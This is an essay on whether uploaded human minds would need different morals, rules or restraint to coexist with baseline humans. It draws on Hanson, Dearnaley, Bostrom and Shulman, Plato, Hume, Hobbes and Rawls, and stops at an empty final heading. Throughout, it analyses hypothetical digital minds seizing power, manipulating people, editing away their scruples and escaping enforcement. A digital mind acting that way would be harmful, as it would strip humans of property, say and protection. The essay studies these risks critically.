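# Would uploaded people need a different morality to live alongside humans?

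## What an uploaded person is, and three meanings of "a different morality"

An uploaded person, or upload, is a person whose mind runs as software copied in detail from their brain. Nobody has made one, but philosophers and economists have argued for decades about how uploads would live, and especially about how they would get on with baseline humans (biological humans who have been neither uploaded nor enhanced). An upload would begin with the desires and conscience of one particular human, and might then gain abilities that no human has ever had. Writers who say that ordinary human morality would not be enough for the two groups to share a world often mean quite different things by it.

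The economist Robin Hanson gave an early and still clear account of the method in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Suppose scientists learn to model small parts of the brain, such as single cells or synapses (the junctions between cells), well enough to predict how each part changes as it interacts with its neighbours. They then take one brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and run the whole model on a computer. If the models of the parts are good enough, the whole will respond to the world as the original brain did. Hanson compares this to "porting" a program to a new kind of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as she understands the language it is written in. So uploads could arrive before anyone understood how a brain produces a personality or a sense of right and wrong, and they would have both because the original brains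 did.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them through the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the author's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, an essay on the ethics of uploads, treats this distinction as a technicality and would accept a model that merely imitates one person closely. But the distinction matters for the moral question, because great power over other people would be a new situation for almost any upload, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect simulations to fail in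 new situations. We can therefore predict an upload's conduct from human conduct only if the upload is an emulation.

Whether an upload would feel anything is a separate dispute. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively claim that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious, and that becoming one could count as surviving. Hanson expected some people to doubt that an emulation would feel anything, but pointed out that it would have to act as if it did. Baseline humans worried about their own safety need only Hanson's point about behavior, but what they would owe uploads in return depends much more on whether uploads feel anything.

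The largest whole-brain wiring map so far covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fruit fly, while a human brain has about 86 billion. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology described the map in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have mapped about one cubic millimetre of human cortex in comparable detail, and that nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. A wiring map also lacks much that a working brain needs, such as the exact strength and delay of each synapse. After enthusiasts connected the fly map to video games, the neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies".

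### What software may allow

Uploads are morally interesting mostly because, once a mind is software, people might copy it, speed it up, back it up, merge it with another or edit it.

Hanson thought copying was the most dramatic possibility. A machine reads the state of one upload's brain and writes it into a second, while the first carries on. The two minds are identical for an instant, then diverge as their experiences differ. The copy needs no childhood or schooling, so a copy of a contract lawyer can practise contract law at once. The upload population could therefore grow as fast as factories make the hardware and somebody pays for it. A backup is the same kind of read-out, stored in case of accident, and Hanson supposed it would give near immortality to those who could afford it.

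Merging and editing are more speculative. Dearnaley thinks that copies that have diverged for hours, days or months could almost certainly be merged again, though he gives no method. He expects minor upgrades to a mind to be feasible and leaves open whether larger ones would be. Bostrom and Shulman imagine electronic interventions that directly reprogram a digital mind's goals, with or without its consent. A person might use them to stick to her better intentions despite a passing temptation, or a government might use them to install loyalty. One safeguard they suggest is to let an earlier saved state of the same mind inspect and veto changes.

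Uploads might also run faster than human brains. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so an upload running at a thousand times human speed would live through a thousand days, or about 2.7 years, in one calendar day. In a calendar month it would live through about 82 years, a full human lifetime. Hanson noted, however, that the first fast uploads would be working with slow colleagues and with machinery built for human reflexes, and might find that the extra speed wasn't worth the cost of the hardware. He also wondered whether a mind would go mad, or stop learning, after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would have a thousand years of experience after one calendar year.

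An upload who uses none of this, and lives as one copy at human speed, can hold one conversation at a time and do one person's work. Even with a backup, she is no more of a threat to her neighbours than she was before she was uploaded. She also needs somebody to keep her hardware running, and Bostrom and Shulman point out that the owner of a private computer could imprison, copy or murder a digital mind inside it without anyone outside noticing. In her case, the power gap (the difference between what uploads can do to humans and what humans can do in return) may favour humans.

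So uploading by itself settles very little about morality. Much depends on which abilities uploads use, how many uploads use them, and who controls the machines. A society that allowed backups but forbade mass copying would face a different problem from one that allowed both. Dearnaley would similarly either forbid the abilities, except for one or two harmless ones such as backup, or attach costs and controls to their use.

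### Coexistence, and what uploads might need for it

Coexistence here means a lasting state in which baseline humans keep their lives, their property and a say over their own affairs while uploads live too. Humans and uploads would not be coexisting if uploads kept humans comfortable but decided everything for them, if humans could still vote but had lost their property, or if humans had secured their position by deleting every upload.

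The definition does not require equal wealth. Bostrom and Shulman consider a division that gives humans 0.01 percent of all resources and the rest to digital minds that would benefit from them more. Because they expect digital minds to create astronomical wealth, they suggest that ordinary humans might find this at least 90 percent as desirable as having everything. The figure is open to doubt, but the example shows that a tiny share need not mean poverty, and that the danger for humans is losing their share or never receiving it.

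A lasting arrangement is harder to achieve if uploads run much faster than humans. Bostrom and Shulman observe that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property continue at their historical rate, measured in the time digital minds experience, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. Suppose, for illustration, that a society has one such upheaval every hundred years as its members experience time. If those members run at a thousand times human speed, an upheaval happens about every five weeks by the calendar, and a human who lives to eighty goes through 800 of them. An arrangement that uploads consider long-established could end within a few calendar months. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think human security would require an extremely stable peace, well beyond what any human society has achieved.

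The claim that uploads would need "a different morality" to live alongside humans could mean any of three things. They might need new rules, because the same basic principles lead to different rules when applied to the different facts about uploads. They might need different values, so that they care about different things for their own sake or weigh the same things differently. Or they might need stronger restraint, because they would hold human values but have to act on them despite temptations that humans often give in to.

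Suppose a very fast upload trades in electricity on the same market where a town of baseline humans buys its winter supply. Trading law assumes that both sides have time to read an offer, so an upload who obeyed every existing law could buy up the town's supply before anyone there had finished reading the morning's prices. Requiring offers to humans to stay open for a day would solve this problem. This new rule would rest on an old principle, that a trader should not exploit people who have no chance to respond.

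Suppose instead that the upload has edited away her sympathy for slower people and no longer minds whether the town freezes. Her values have changed for the worse. People who propose different values as a condition of coexistence usually want uploads to change in the other direction, and to care about baseline humans more than most humans care about strangers.

In the last version of the case, the rule is in place and the upload thinks it is just. She also sees that she could break it without anyone finding out, and that the profit would pay for another hundred copies of herself. Many decent people have given in to smaller temptations. Saying that uploads need stronger restraint means that she has to be more dependable in that position than humans have tended to be.

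These are separate claims that call for different remedies. A legislature can supply new rules. Giving uploads different values would require changing what they want or choosing whom to upload. Restraint might come from character, though courts and inspectors can impose some of it from outside. Dearnaley, whose main worry is people with ordinary human nature holding power, lists remedies of all these kinds: a long list of rules for using the new abilities, a requirement that uploads be modified to care more reliably about others, and close supervision by a superintelligent AI. Someone could consistently accept the first and reject the other two.

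Uploads "must" have a trait or follow a rule only if coexistence would fail without it. Many other things would merely help. For example, it would help if fast uploads were patient with slow conversation, but a lasting peace could probably survive some rudeness. The stricter claim is hard to establish because one safeguard can often replace another. If outside enforcement is good enough, uploads may need only the restraint of ordinary people, and if nobody is allowed to make copies, a further rule about copies is unnecessary.

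### The voting example

Voting is the clearest example of how a new rule can follow from an old principle. Suppose a town has 1,000 human voters and one upload, who makes 1,001 copies of herself. An hour later, the copies still agree about everything, including local politics. Each copy is an adult with opinions and a stake in the town, so under the usual rule of one person, one vote, each copy votes. The copies now win every ballot without cheating, even when all 1,000 humans vote against them.

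Dearnaley proposes counting original biological individuals, a rule he calls "One Upload, One Vote". An upload inherits the original person's single vote and shares it with any copies she makes, and with the biological original if that person is still alive. In the town, the upload and her 1,001 copies would have one vote among 1,002 minds, and the humans would outvote them by 1,000 to 1. The rule follows a principle people already accept, that everyone's say should count equally. Giving each mind a vote was a good way to apply that principle while nobody could copy minds. Once somebody can, keeping the principle means changing the rule, which also removes any reason to make copies for their votes.

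The rule becomes harder to justify as copies diverge, and fast copies diverge quickly. At a thousand times human speed, two copies who part on a Monday have lived nearly eleven years apart by Friday. At some point it becomes odd to treat them as one voter, since human twins also start life much alike and each get a vote. Hanson wrote in 1994 that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification, and that law and custom would need richer concepts of identity to deal with copies that are alike to different degrees. Dearnaley says that somebody will have to write rules for dividing the vote, but does not propose any.

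As well as the vote, he would divide one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth among the copies, which is much harder to defend as an application of existing ideas of fairness. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same conscious program contain twice as much experience as one. If they are right, hurting a thousand copies is a thousand times as bad as hurting one, and a rule that gave each copy a thousandth of a person's worth would permit a lot of cruelty. They suggest only that copies made by illegal mass replication might face limits on their political power while keeping the same moral status as anyone else. The voting problem gives a reason to limit the copies' political power, but not to give less weight to what happens to them.

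According to Bostrom and Shulman, once minds that reliably support any cause can be mass-produced, a society has to do at least one of two things: modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the making of such minds. It could therefore keep its voting rules if it regulated copying. Bostrom and Shulman see a similar difficulty for a universal basic income, which pays every person and would need limits on reproduction fairly soon if one person could become a thousand in an afternoon.

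Both cases illustrate Bostrom and Shulman's general point that current human norms cannot always simply be carried over to a society that includes digital minds. One of their reasons is that digital minds could be of many kinds, some with natures very different from ours. This applies only weakly to uploads, who start out with a human nature. But Bostrom and Shulman add that because copying is easy, even a digital mind otherwise equivalent to a biological one may require different rules on reproduction, and this applies fully to uploads. Some of the resulting rules would protect uploads rather than restrain them. Stealing software is a property crime today, but they note that it can amount to kidnapping when the software is a person.

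All of this could become law without changing anyone's values. The upload in the town might even agree that one shared vote is fair. But she would still have 1,001 allies who think as she does, and if they were already running the town, whether they handed it back would depend on their restraint.

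## The argument from temptation

In the second book of Plato's *Republic*, a young Athenian named Glaucon tells a story about an ancestor of Gyges who finds a ring that lets him become invisible. The man seduces the queen, kills the king and takes over the kingdom. Glaucon then imagines a second ring and asks whether anyone who wore it would behave better. He argues that nobody would, because people act justly only when they have to.

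Glaucon doesn't believe this himself. McAleer (2020), in *Plato's Republic*, describes him as a devil's advocate who puts the case for injustice as strongly as he can so that Socrates will refute it. His brother Adeimantus allows that a few people of "godlike character" find injustice disgusting. McAleer also cautions that if most people find it obvious that they would use the ring as the man did, this may reveal more about their culture than about human nature. He thinks human nature is perhaps better left to psychology and evolutionary biology. The same caution applies to stories about uploads.

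The ring makes its wearer invisible, so he can do wrong without anyone catching, punishing or resisting him. An upload might have the same impunity in plain view, if she acted too fast for anyone to respond or had too many copies for anyone to stop.

Socrates gives his full answer only in Books VIII and IX. He divides the soul into reason, spirit (the part that loves honour) and appetite, and he thinks that in a just person the three are in harmony under reason. In the most unjust person, the tyrant, lawless appetites rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato’s Ethics and Politics in The Republic*, the tyrant's appetites have no limit, so he always wants more than he can get and feels poor. He regrets having failed to satisfy them and fears he will fail again. McAleer adds that he can't have friends, since he treats everyone as a rival or a tool. So on Socrates'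 account, injustice harms the unjust person even if nobody catches him.

This works better against tyrants than against people who cheat occasionally. McAleer cites the philosopher David Hume's "sensible knave", who generally behaves well but cheats when nobody will find out. The knave is not a slave to his appetites and may sleep soundly. Socrates insists that cheats are eventually exposed, but McAleer points out that a list of exposed cheats can't show that none go unexposed. An upload who once took a town's winter electricity but otherwise kept her promises would be much more like the knave than the tyrant.

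If injustice brings regret and fear, an upload may also be able to edit those feelings out of her mind, an option Plato never considered. Socrates could reply that this would leave her even worse off, like someone who numbs a burned hand instead of taking it out of the fire. But she wouldn't feel worse off, so the reply would be unlikely to stop her.

Even with a perfect proof that injustice harms the unjust, baseline humans would not know whether they were safe from uploads, because people often do things they know are bad for them. Socrates thinks the right education can make a city's guardians dependable by fixing good dispositions in them so deeply that, in a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, they last "through everything". Uploads would need the lasting dispositions he hopes for if their restraint had to come from character alone.

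### Dearnaley's argument

In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley makes a similar argument about uploads, aimed at people who assume that an upload must be safe because it has human values. It comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Having human desires is not the same as caring about other humans.
2. Conscience alone does not keep people decent, so societies also need law.
3. Law works because nobody far outstrips the people who enforce it.
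4. Uploads who upgraded themselves would far outstrip them.
5. Therefore ordinary conscience and ordinary law would not be enough to restrain upgraded uploads.

A thief and a car's owner are in conflict because they both want the same car. Dearnaley says that really wanting what is good for somebody else is unusual enough among humans to have its own name, love. He gives Stalin as an example of a man who had human desires but did not care about other humans.

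Dearnaley grants that most people have a working conscience, apart from the few percent who are psychopaths. But if conscience were enough, he says, nobody would have bothered to develop locks. In a footnote he notes that Canadians famously leave their doors unlocked, and jokingly wonders whether to credit their characters or the Mounties. Where people have both a conscience and a police force, we can't tell from their good behaviour which is responsible. He also remarks that police in most places solve shockingly few crimes short of murder. If so, burglars often go unpunished, yet most people don't burgle. Conscience, habit and concern for reputation probably restrain people more than he allows, at least when the temptation is small.

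When Dearnaley restated the argument in 2026, he put more weight on equality. He argued that humans do not reliably care about one another but are good at forming alliances with people about as powerful as themselves. This seems right about policing. A town doesn't need an officer stronger than every criminal, because several ordinary people together can overpower almost anyone. An upload who could copy herself would take away their advantage in numbers. Dearnaley also expects that uploads could, with a little work, exchange information at a good fraction of the rate between the two halves of a brain. A gang of uploads could then coordinate far more closely than the officers pursuing them.

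None of this applies to an upload who lives as one copy at human speed. One reader commented on *3. Uploading* that somebody could power down the troublemakers or copy them less often. That would work as long as humans controlled the machines and noticed the trouble in time.

Dearnaley thinks uploads would lose out along with baseline humans, because uploads would also compete with one another. He imagines a person who uploads early, raises her IQ to 1,000 and is still helpless against someone with Stalin's morals and an IQ of 10,000. (These scores are only illustrative, since IQ tests rank people against a population.) Most uploads would therefore have their own reason to want the strongest upload restrained.

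### Three ways out

Dearnaley sees three ways to avoid disaster. A society could keep everyone's abilities similar, change the uploads' ethics, or impose strong social controls. Any one of these might be enough, so showing that upgraded uploads would be dangerous doesn't prove that they *must* have a different morality. That would also require showing that limits on abilities and social controls would fail, even in combination.

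The big advantage of limits is that they preserve the conditions under which ordinary law works. If no upload may run at more than twice human speed, the police only have to deal with people roughly as capable as themselves. But a single upload who evaded the limits could become too capable for the police to deal with, and the better everyone else complies, the more an evader gains. Dearnaley worries about a race in which whoever improves fastest ends up running everything.

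Dearnaley believes that once some people are more than two or three times as intelligent as others, the smartest will take massive advantage of the rest unless something even smarter stops them. He thinks human police could not do this, and uploaded police would face the same temptations as everyone else. He therefore wants the legal system to be an artificial intelligence at least twice as smart as the smartest upload, with no desire except the good of the people it serves. He admits that building such an AI looks very hard.

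He thinks changing the uploads would be even harder. Engineers would have to give a human mind the same selflessness they are struggling to give a machine, and then somebody would have to persuade every upload to accept the treatment. Another of his readers disagreed about the engineering. He expected researchers with full access to read and rewrite an emulated brain to make more progress than they would with a relatively unfamiliar artificial network, though he conceded that the experiments would be "pretty dystopian".

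Dearnaley concludes that trustworthy AI has to come before uploading. He thinks uploading without trustworthy AI is more likely to end in catastrophe than AI without uploading. But his preferred remedy would not change the morality of uploads.

### What uploads would be tempted to do

Outvoting humans with copies may be the easiest temptation to give in to, because it might not feel wrong. An upload who copied herself to do honest work could end up with a voting majority without seeking one, and she would have to give it up to avoid outvoting humans.

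Manipulation would be a constant temptation for fast uploads. At a thousand times human speed, an upload has nearly 17 minutes to think for every second a human speaks, and she could rehearse her reply on a copy of herself. Dearnaley expects superhuman persuasion to do harm even when people mean to use it only for good. He warns that a very moral person might become an autocrat who micromanages everybody else. Even if such an autocrat kept humans comfortable, her rule over them would not be coexistence.

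Uploads might also seize land, electricity or hardware. Dearnaley is certain that they would have reasons to, even though software can give every one of them a palace with servants. People who hold power also want security, financial reserves and the admiration of their near-equals. They want real houses for relatives who are still biological, and they want other people to behave as they think right. The computers that simulate the palaces would also use electricity that a town might need.

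Seized power is also hard to give back. Dearnaley notes that dictators almost never retire, because they have made too many enemies to be safe without power. He has sometimes wondered whether a comfortable witness protection programme for dictators would improve the world. An upload who had overstepped and regretted it might need similar protection.

Editing other people's minds is a temptation that no human ruler has had in this form. Dearnaley thinks mind control, torture and thought police would all be far more effective in a virtual world. The first victims would be other uploads, since a baseline human's brain does not run on a computer.

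An upload might also edit her own conscience. She could switch off a scruple for an afternoon, do something profitable, and plan to switch the scruple back on in the evening. But by then she would lack the scruple and might see no reason to restore it. This temptation is especially dangerous because giving in to it weakens her resistance to all the others. A veto held by an earlier saved state of her mind could protect her, if she arranged it while she still wanted protection.

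### How rare lapses add up

Most people would resist most of these temptations most of the time. A large population of uploads could still be in trouble, because a small chance of failure adds up over many people and years. Nobody has measured how often an upload would have a lapse, meaning that she gives in to a serious temptation. If the chance were 0.1 percent for each year she lived through, she would average a thousand years between lapses.

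Over 10,000 upload-years, the expected number of lapses is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. That could be 10,000 uploads living for a year at human speed, or ten uploads running for one calendar year at a thousand times human speed. If the lapses are independent, the chance of having none is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. For a 99 percent chance of having none, each upload's yearly risk would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

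Better enforcement can reduce the number of lasting lapses, just as better character can. If the police caught and reversed 99 of every 100 lapses, ten lapses a year would become one lasting lapse every ten years, without any change in the uploads. If the uploads outpaced the police and almost none of their lapses were caught, that reduction would have to come from better character.

Copies of one person might not lapse independently, since they would tend to find the same things tempting and make the same excuses. The table compares three populations of 10,000 uploads, all living at human speed and each with a 0.1 percent risk of lapsing. It assumes that copies in the same group lapse together or not at all.

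| Population | Average lapses a year | Chance of a year with none | Chance of a century with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 different people | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | Practically zero |
| 100 people with 100 copies each | 10 | 90 percent | 1 in 22,000 |
| One person with 10,000 copies | 10 | 99.9 percent | 90 percent |

The average is the same in every row, but the dangers are very different. With 10,000 different people, about ten lapse each year, and the other 9,990 or so can stop them and repair the damage. With 10,000 copies of one person, nobody lapses in almost every year, but when one copy lapses they all do, leaving no honest upload to help.

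If a single lapse could not be undone, for example because the upload responsible took permanent control of everything, a varied group of uploads would be more dangerous to humans than copies of one person. Among 10,000 different people, somebody would lapse after about five weeks on average, and coexistence would end. The copies of one person would have a 90 percent chance of getting through a century without a lapse. Variety among uploads therefore helps humans only if the other uploads can contain a lapse. A society that wanted that benefit would first have to make sure that no single upload could do anything irreversible.

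The calculation treats all uploads as equally risky, but real people aren't. If one upload in a hundred had a 10 percent chance of a lapse each year and the rest had none, 10,000 uploads would still average ten lapses a year. Then 9,900 of them would need no more restraint than they already had, and the remedy would be to identify the other hundred. We can't tell from an average rate whether everybody needs a stronger character or only a few people do.

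### Objections to the argument

Dearnaley's evidence that power makes people dangerous consists mostly of dictators, and in *3. Uploading* he concedes that they may be "a biased sample". People become dictators by wanting power very much and being ruthless enough to get it, so their conduct is weak evidence of what a nurse or a plumber would do with the same power. Experiments on power and the records of more ordinary officials are better evidence of that. But the bias may matter less than it seems. If uploads could upgrade themselves freely, those who wanted power most would tend to become the most powerful, so dictators might be a fair sample of the uploads humans had most reason to fear.

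A more serious problem is that Dearnaley sets the standard too high. He says that a being we could trust with great power would have no self-interested desires, and would want to survive only so that it could go on helping. He compares such a being to an angel, and points out that not even the love of very good parents meets this standard. Humans do fall short of it, but they don't have to meet it to coexist. Someone who cares mostly about her own career can still leave other people and their property alone, and most of us already treat strangers this way.

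Powerful uploads would need to be dependable, which is different from being selfless. An upload who felt only mild goodwill towards humans, but whose chance of robbing them was one in a million a year, would be a safer neighbour than one who loved humanity but had a 0.1 percent chance of deciding to run everyone's life for them. Dearnaley shows convincingly that humans lack an angel's selflessness. He gives less reason to think that they couldn't be dependable enough, though given the arithmetic, they might have to be very dependable if enforcement were weak.

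Other people consider uploads fairly safe because they would be human. A 2025 essay, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, argues that a typical upload would care "at least a little bit" about the person it was copied from. The essayist expects that his own upload would feel sentimental about him and would not scheme against him, even if it ran much faster. If an upload like this gained control of everything, he thinks, it would carefully protect its original and try to improve that person's life. He makes an exception for an upload whose original forced it to work constantly for no reward, since it might try to escape and take over the original's life.

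He is confident about this but offers little argument for it, beyond saying that he has never seen a solid one against it. He also accepts that an upload could go insane if it ran 10,000 times faster than its surroundings, and that without countermeasures an upload would tend to drift from its original.

Even if he is right, the claim covers very few people. An upload could protect its original and her family and friends while taking everything that belonged to everyone else. This would not surprise the essayist, who does not believe in shared "human values" and hopes only to match one upload to one person. If the scan destroyed the brain, there would be no original left to care about. Baseline humans, who have never been uploaded, would have no upload to protect them, so their safety would depend on how other people's uploads treated strangers.

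## Moral philosophy on whether the strong owe justice to the weak

In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us "feel the effects of their resentment". He thought that "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but that we would not owe them justice and they could have no rights or property against us. They would keep their possessions only as long as we let them, and only our compassion and kindness would restrain us.

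Suppose that fast uploads with many copies are the strong ones and baseline humans are the creatures who can't resist. If Hume is right, ordinary justice would not cover the humans. An upload who took a town's winter electricity would do the town no injustice, because the town would never have owned it. She would have been unkind if people froze, but perhaps not if she left them just enough to keep warm.

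Gentle treatment might keep humans alive, but it would not amount to coexistence. Hume describes such a relationship as "absolute command" on one side and "servile obedience" on the other. So any property humans had, or any say over their own affairs, would be a favour that uploads could withdraw.

The thought experiment might at first apply the other way round, with humans as the stronger party, since a lone upload running on somebody else's computer couldn't resist them. If humans told her that they owed her kindness but not justice, they could hardly complain if she said the same to them once she was stronger.

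### The circumstances of justice

Hume's conclusion follows from his view that justice is a virtue only because it is useful to society. He supports this view by imagining circumstances in which justice would be useless. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would bother with property, just as nobody now claims to own the air. If people cared about others as much as about themselves, they wouldn't need fences or promises. After a shipwreck, survivors may grab whatever keeps them afloat, no matter who owned it, and a good man who falls among ruffians where there is no law may arm himself with the nearest sword.

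Ordinary life lies between these extremes. Goods are scarce, but work can produce more of them, and people favour themselves and their friends but can learn the advantages of fairness. The philosopher John Rawls later popularised the name "circumstances of justice" for such conditions (Cruise, 2020, *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*). Many writers add rough equality of power to the list because of what Hume says about the weak creatures.

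Uploads could also upset the other two conditions. Hume says that among perfectly benevolent people, each would be "a second self to another", which would be almost literally true of copies. A thousand recent copies of one upload might share everything and have little use for justice among themselves. But they might not be as generous to anyone else. Hume notes that a family adopts the rules it needs without applying them to the rest of mankind.

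Copying could also produce extreme scarcity. If uploads multiplied until there was barely enough electricity to run them, they would be in something like a permanent shipwreck, and Hume would find it hard to blame them for seizing a town's supply. So a limit on copying could help keep both groups in circumstances where justice still applied, as well as protect human voters.

### Equality in Hobbes, Rawls and Gauthier

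A century before Hume, Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) started from the claim that humans are roughly equal. The weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others in the same danger. Hobbes thought people's minds were even more equal than their bodies, because prudence is only experience, which "equal time equally bestows on all men". Since nobody is safe, everybody has a reason to give up the right to do as they like, provided others give it up too.

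Each part of this argument would fail for uploads who used all their abilities. An upload who was assassinated might lose only her memories since her last backup. With enough copies of herself, she could outnumber the people who joined together against her. And if she ran fast, she would gain more experience than they did in the same amount of time.

In the chapter of *Leviathan* titled *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, Hobbes says that if there had been a man of "Power Irresistible", he would have had no reason not to rule everybody at his own discretion. Hobbes uses this to explain God's right to rule, which he bases on omnipotence rather than on God's having created us or being gracious to us. By the same reasoning, an upload whom humans could not resist would have a right to rule them, however she treated them.

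An upload with rivals would probably not have irresistible power. Uploads of roughly equal strength would still have Hobbes's reasons for making peace, but they could make it among themselves and leave humans out. Humans could try to get a treaty while they still controlled the power stations. But Hobbes thought promises bind people only through fear of the consequences of breaking them, so the treaty would lose its force once humans lost that control. He also thought people who can't trust each other have good reason to master their rivals before the rivals become dangerous. Humans who followed this reasoning would keep every upload weak or delete them all.

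A power stronger than both uploaded people and humans could enforce a treaty between them. Hobbes thought justice needed such a power even among ordinary people, and Dearnaley gives a similar role to his superintelligent legal system.

Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) took over most of Hume's list. Cruise notes that Rawls replaces Hume's limited benevolence with interests that differ and often conflict. Rawls also assumes that people's powers are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest. Once these conditions hold, he tries to stop power from affecting the result by asking which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. An upload who didn't know whether she was a baseline human would have strong reason to protect baseline humans. But if uploads could dominate humans, it is unclear whether she would have to consider that she might be human.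 If she didn't, Rawls's theory might not protect humans at all.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) treats morality as a bargain for mutual advantage, in which everyone who accepts its limits does better than they would without it. Taylor, in *The Circumstances of Justice* (2014), describes Gauthier as assuming that traditional morality has failed and trying to replace it with limits that a fully rational person would accept. Such a person has no reason to accept limits for the sake of someone who offers nothing in return. Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities would fall outside such a morality.

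Under Hobbes's and Gauthier's views, justice would not protect baseline humans who had nothing to offer uploads, and these humans would be worse off than under Hume's view. Taylor points out that Hobbes and Gauthier both treat justice as the whole of morality. Neither has a separate duty of kindness to protect people whom justice leaves out.

### What kindness could protect

Hume does recognise a duty to the weak, and his defenders rely on it. The philosopher Allen Buchanan worried that if people who can't contribute have no rights, the strong could test bullets on them, slaughter them for food or bronze them to make statues. Cruise replies that we can still have moral obligations to creatures to whom we don't owe justice. On his reading of Hume, we are morally obliged to do something if we would disapprove of failing to do it when judging impartially, without our usual bias towards people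 close to us. Obligations to the powerless could be quite strict, even though they would not be obligations of justice.

People alive today are already in a similar position towards future generations, who can neither resist nor repay them. Taylor argues that we owe those generations imperfect duties, which leave some choice about how and how much to help, rather than duties of distributive justice. Baseline humans would want uploads to have firmer duties that leave less choice.

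Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, doubts that kindness would be enough. She says that humanity, as Hume describes it, "feels extensive, but acts narrow". People feel sorry for distant strangers but mostly help their friends and families, and Hume doesn't consider them vicious for it. An upload could sincerely pity the town and still give the electricity to copies of her friends. Zagorac adds that kindness does not oblige the strong to protect interests of the weak that conflict with their own, or to strengthen the weak. So even a kind upload would have no duty to give humans the means to resist her.

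Hume's own evidence is also discouraging. He says that Europeans who imagined themselves vastly superior to Native Americans threw off even the restraints "of humanity".

The strong can also be kind and still wrong about what the weak need. Zagorac describes a case from the philosopher Michael Ridge, in which the crew of an advanced spaceship finds rational beings whose planet faces an ecological disaster. The crew can take them to another planet where they would live equally well. The inhabitants know about the disaster but refuse to leave, so the crew moves them by force, convinced that it is doing good. Uploads might take over a badly run human government with the same conviction, and might even run it better. The planet's inhabitants lacked a right to refuse, which would have protected their choice even if it was foolish.

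The case also matters for proposals to make uploads more caring. The inhabitants needed a right even though the crew was benevolent, whereas Hume thought that perfect benevolence would make justice useless. Estlund (2016), in *What Is Circumstantial about Justice?*, argues that justice might still apply even among morally flawless people. Cruise reports a simpler argument for rules among the perfectly benevolent: two people who are each determined to put the other's interests first will get in each other's way unless they coordinate. He doubts that such rules would count as justice. For humans, being protected matters more than whether the rules are called justice, and a population of very caring uploads would still need rules about when humans may say no.

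### Whether Hume excludes the weak

The philosopher Annette Baier thought that Hume's claim about the weak creatures needed a more charitable reading. *Hume on Resentment* (Baier, 1980) observes that Hume seems to assume that rules can't cover creatures who had no part in making them. But children have rights under laws made by adults. Baier suggests that Hume is best understood as saying that rules made to serve the strong "cannot be depended on" to restrain them in their dealings with the weak. On this reading, Hume is describing what the strong can't be relied on to do, and he leaves open what they owe the weak.

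If Baier is right, uploads could write laws that gave baseline humans full rights, and humans would really have those rights but couldn't make uploads obey the laws. The comparison with children is partly encouraging, because uploads would remember being baseline humans, just as adults remember being children. But adults also know that children will grow up and may one day look after them. Uploads would have a similar reason to be careful with humans only if humans could still become uploads.

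Cruise thinks Hume's condition for justice is interdependence, not equal strength. Hume usually supports a condition by describing the extremes on either side of it. Here, one extreme is the weak creatures, who are completely dependent, and the other is solitary beings who can each survive and reproduce without help. These beings are completely independent but not especially strong, and Hume says they would have no use for justice either. Cruise adds that strength can't be the test, because many animals are stronger than humans and Hume still leaves them out.

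Hope (2010) also defends Hume against Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum, arguing that Hume's conditions for justice do not assume that justice exists for mutual advantage. If Hope is right, grouping Hume with Gauthier is a mistake, even though both connect justice with cooperation.

Interdependence would protect humans for a while. Uploads who needed humans to run power stations and chip factories would owe them justice, even if the uploads were already much stronger. But once uploads had machines that could do all the physical work, humans would be in the same position as Hume's creatures, and uploads would no longer owe them justice.

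Speed could weaken the protection even sooner. According to Cruise, Hume thought people need governments because the harm from breaking a rule seems remote compared with the immediate gain. For an upload running at a thousand times human speed, a court date next month would be a lifetime away. Cruise also says social life depends on people being able to hold one another to account, which slow humans would find hard to do.

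Limongi (2025), in *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume*, reads Hume as asking how far an existing system of justice can extend. Hume says that justice expanded from families to whole societies and then beyond them, as people found it useful to deal with one another. Human law came before uploads, so humans would already belong to the system rather than be asking to join one that uploads had built. But Hume thought that rules lose their force where they stop being useful, so belonging first would not by itself keep humans within the system.

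Limongi also argues that any creature living among us could make us feel its resentment to some degree, because on Hume's theory of sympathy we catch feelings from other people's faces and voices. This is plausible for new uploads, who would start with human sympathies. But Hume wrote about feeling the *effects* of resentment, and a pang of sympathy is a small effect compared with a riot or a lawsuit. Sympathy might also work badly across a large difference in speed, since ten seconds of angry shouting would last nearly three hours for an upload running a thousand times faster.

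Hume gives women as an example of weaker people gaining rights. He says that men in many nations kept women in something like slavery and were strong enough to continue if they stayed united, but that women were commonly able to break up the men's alliance and share in the rights of society. Baseline humans might gain rights in a similar way, because uploads would have human parents, children and spouses. An upload who loved one of them might side with humans against other uploads.

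### Kant and Nussbaum

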